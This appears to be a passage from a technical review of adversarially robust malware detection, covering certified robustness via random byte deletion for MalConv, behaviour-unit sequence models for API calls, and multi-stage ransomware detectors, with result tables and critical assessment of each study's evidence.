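A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a verdict will stay the same for every change within a stated limit. Huang and colleagues define the limit by edit distance, the smallest number of single deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The distance from "kitten" to "sitting" is 3, because it takes two substitutions and one insertion. A certificate of radius *r* for a file *x* guarantees that

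*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) for every *x′* whose edit distance from *x* is at most *r*

where *f* is the classifier. The guarantee covers all sequences within that distance, including many that would not work as programs.

To obtain such a guarantee, Huang and colleagues make many incomplete copies of a file, deleting each element at random with probability *p*. An ordinary classifier, trained on incomplete files, judges every copy, and the majority decides. Suppose that someone has edited *r* elements. With probability *p*<sup>*r*</sup>, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining copy could just as well have come from the original file. The edits can therefore lower the winning class's share of the vote, μ, by at most 1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>. The verdict holds as long as the share stays at or above one half, which gives the largest certified radius:

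*r*\* = ⌊ln(3/2 − μ) / ln *p*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If *p* is 0.995, the radius is 138 when every copy receives the same verdict and 101 when 90% of them agree.

Because nobody can test every possible copy, the system estimates the vote from a sample. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the verdict and another 4,000 for the certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. If the sample doesn't support a verdict clearly enough, the system abstains.

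They tested the method on Windows programs with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes. One version deleted or kept single bytes. Another used a disassembler to group the bytes of each machine instruction, so that it deleted or kept whole instructions. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered files and the median certified radius for two collections, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed.

| Collection | Share deleted | Accuracy, by byte | Median radius, bytes | Accuracy, by instruction | Median radius, instructions or other elements |
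|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none | not applicable | not applicable |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 97.9% | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 97.6% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 96.8% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 86.1% | 689 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none | not applicable | not applicable |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | not reported | not reported |
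| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | not reported | not reported |

Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowers accuracy on Sleipnir2 by only 2.4 percentage points, and 91% of the test files receive a correct verdict that is guaranteed to hold for up to 128 edits. But the lost accuracy is mainly in malware detection. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the protected network missed about 7% of the malware, while the ordinary one missed 1.8%.

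The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. With 99% of the bytes deleted, accuracy fell by less than one point on Sleipnir2 and by 12 points on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection may be easy on their data because some clues, such as file size or byte frequencies, survive deletion. Source bias could also make detection easier on Sleipnir2, because its malware came from VirusShare and its harmless programs from a Windows 7 machine. Both classes in VTFeed came from VirusTotal, so its larger drop may be the better guide to the effect of deletion.

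A defender can strengthen the guarantee for malicious files by lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict. This weakens the guarantee for harmless files, but nobody gains much by making a harmless program look malicious. In one setting, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones, with almost no change in error rates.

A radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the median file, while published ways of altering malware often change tens of thousands of bytes or more. The method still has some effect beyond its guarantee. In tests, it had a lower evasion rate than the ordinary network against four of six such ways of altering programs.

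Certification takes a lot of computing time. At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files took 65 hours when deleting bytes and 140 hours when deleting instructions, or about 17 and 36 seconds per file. The ordinary network needed five minutes for the whole set. Huang and colleagues had not optimised their program, but even an optimised version must classify thousands of copies of each file.

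The mathematics applies to any sequence classifier, including an LSTM that reads opcodes, but the accuracies would not carry over. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a program with 9,884 opcodes, the median for malware in the 2020 collection, would keep only about 49 on average. For FORENSICS, which reads 360 opcodes, fewer than two would remain on average. Deletion also brings together opcodes that were far apart, which removes much of the order that an LSTM is supposed to use. The instruction-level test is the closest evidence, but its network also read headers, stored data and operands. In addition, a certificate for an opcode sequence would cover a limited amount of change to the disassembled listing, not to the file itself.

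Other certificates cover different kinds of change. *DRSM* limits the effect of altering adjacent bytes, with only a marginal loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues object that many published alterations aren't confined to adjacent bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also divides files into chunks, and tests the method on BODMAS with a time-ordered split. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* gives a guarantee in feature space, based on a majority vote over copies with missing or noisy features. To apply it to altered programs, a defender would need to know how much each alteration can change the features.

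### Learning units of behaviour

The 2025 study *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* starts from the idea that a purpose is harder to change than a single event. For example, the calls open, read and close together form a unit whose purpose is to read a file. The system works in three stages:

1. It searches unaltered recordings for short sequences of calls that help to distinguish malicious from harmless behaviour, and stores the best ones as units.
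2. It looks for these units in each new recording, even if other calls come between their elements, and discards calls that belong to no complete unit.
3. One transformer block encodes each unit, and further blocks process the sequence of calls and units before the final verdict.

The researchers illustrate the second stage with letters. Suppose the known units are D–C–H, B–G–A and D–F, and the new sequence is D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A. The first two units are present in full, so the system keeps D, B, G, C, H, A and drops both Es. The third unit does not match because the sequence contains no F.

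The main test used recordings of malicious Android apps with artificial, harmless-looking calls inserted. The table gives F1 scores as the proportion of inserted content rises.

| Method | None | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 98.7% | 96.1% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | not reported | 96.4% | 91.4% | 85.0% |
| Sequence squeezing, which merges calls of similar meaning | not reported | 96.4% | 89.5% | 82.6% |
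| LSTM after extraction of units | not reported | 96.1% | 93.8% | 87.0% |
| Counts of important calls (GuardOL) | not reported | 93.3% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Complete behaviour-unit system | 98.3% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 92.3% |

The plain LSTM's detection rate for malicious sequences fell from 99.2% to 60.7%. The complete system lost much less, and its score on unaltered recordings was only 0.4 points below the LSTM's. Extracting the units also helped the LSTM itself, but about 6% of its alarms were then wrong, compared with about 1% for the plain LSTM.

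The share of the complete system's alarms that were false also rose, from 0.1% on unaltered data to 5.6% at the highest insertion rate. The alteration affected only malicious sequences, so it should not have produced more false alarms on harmless ones. Missed malware reduces the number of correct alarms, which raises the share of false ones, but by far too little to explain the difference. The model or the test data had probably also changed between runs.

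GuardOL, which does not use order, was the most stable method in the table. Its score fell by 2.2 points as inserted content rose from 5% to 40%. The score of the researchers' complete system fell by 4.8 points, although they describe its decline as the smallest. GuardOL was less accurate to begin with, but the comparison suggests that relying on sequence can be a weakness when someone deliberately disturbs it.

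The researchers repeated the comparison on Linux system calls, where their system again had the best scores. In both tests they inserted calls into recorded sequences instead of changing the programs, so the results provide little evidence about substituted or reordered calls. In a harder test, they trained the system on Android apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its average F1 score was 71.9%, which suggests that natural changes in software can be more disruptive than the artificial insertions.

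The analogy with opcodes is loose, because a single opcode reveals far less about a program's purpose than an API call does. Groups of opcodes may also form useful units, but substituting instructions could break up units that depend on exact opcodes. Lu's two-stage LSTM learns from functions, which are larger units, but does not discard unrelated instructions.

### Combining opcodes with other evidence

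A detector can also use evidence that doesn't depend on opcodes. Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues (2026) do this for ransomware in *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning*. In the first stage, decision trees examine the file without running it, using opcode sequences, opcode n-grams, API calls and header data. The trees' training set includes altered samples. Suspicious programs go to a second stage, where an LSTM reads the processor's activity in half-second windows. This stage normally uses simple event counts and switches to detailed traces when the risk seems high or uncertain.

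The table compares the system with three earlier detectors, averaged over four categories of ransomware.

| Detector | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Static features only | 78.4% | 59.6% |
| Processor event counts only | 83.2% | 70.6% |
| Earlier combination of static and dynamic analysis | 76.1% | 65.2% |
| New two-stage system | 91.9% | 87.8% |

The new system lost 4.1 points, and the static detector lost 18.8. These figures support using several kinds of evidence, but they do not measure what opcodes contribute, because the static detector is a different design and was already much weaker on unaltered programs. About 74% of the 518 test samples were ransomware, so flagging everything would have achieved nearly the same accuracy. The new system had also trained on some of the kinds of change used in the test, so its result measures resistance to familiar changes.

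A comparison within the system gives clearer evidence that the second stage helps. Detailed traces raised accuracy on altered programs from 70.8% with event counts alone to 89.6% when used throughout and 88.3% in the adaptive mixture. However, Aboelmagd and colleagues do not explain how they obtained and ran the altered programs, given that the public dataset contains features extracted from Windows programs and the monitoring took place on a Linux computer.

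The order of the stages also limits the protection. The LSTM in the second stage examines only programs that the decision trees in the first stage flag as suspicious, so it can correct their false alarms but cannot catch ransomware that evades them. Running both stages on every program would close this gap but require monitoring many more harmless programs.

Several detectors can instead be used together to catch more altered malware. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found that programs altered to fool one detector were generally less effective against others, including tools that measure how similar a file is to known malware. If two detectors each missed 10% of altered malware independently, both would miss only 1%. But if an alarm from either were enough to block a file, two detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of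 harmless files would together block almost 2%. The benefit would also shrink if both relied on the same opcodes, because a single change could fool both.
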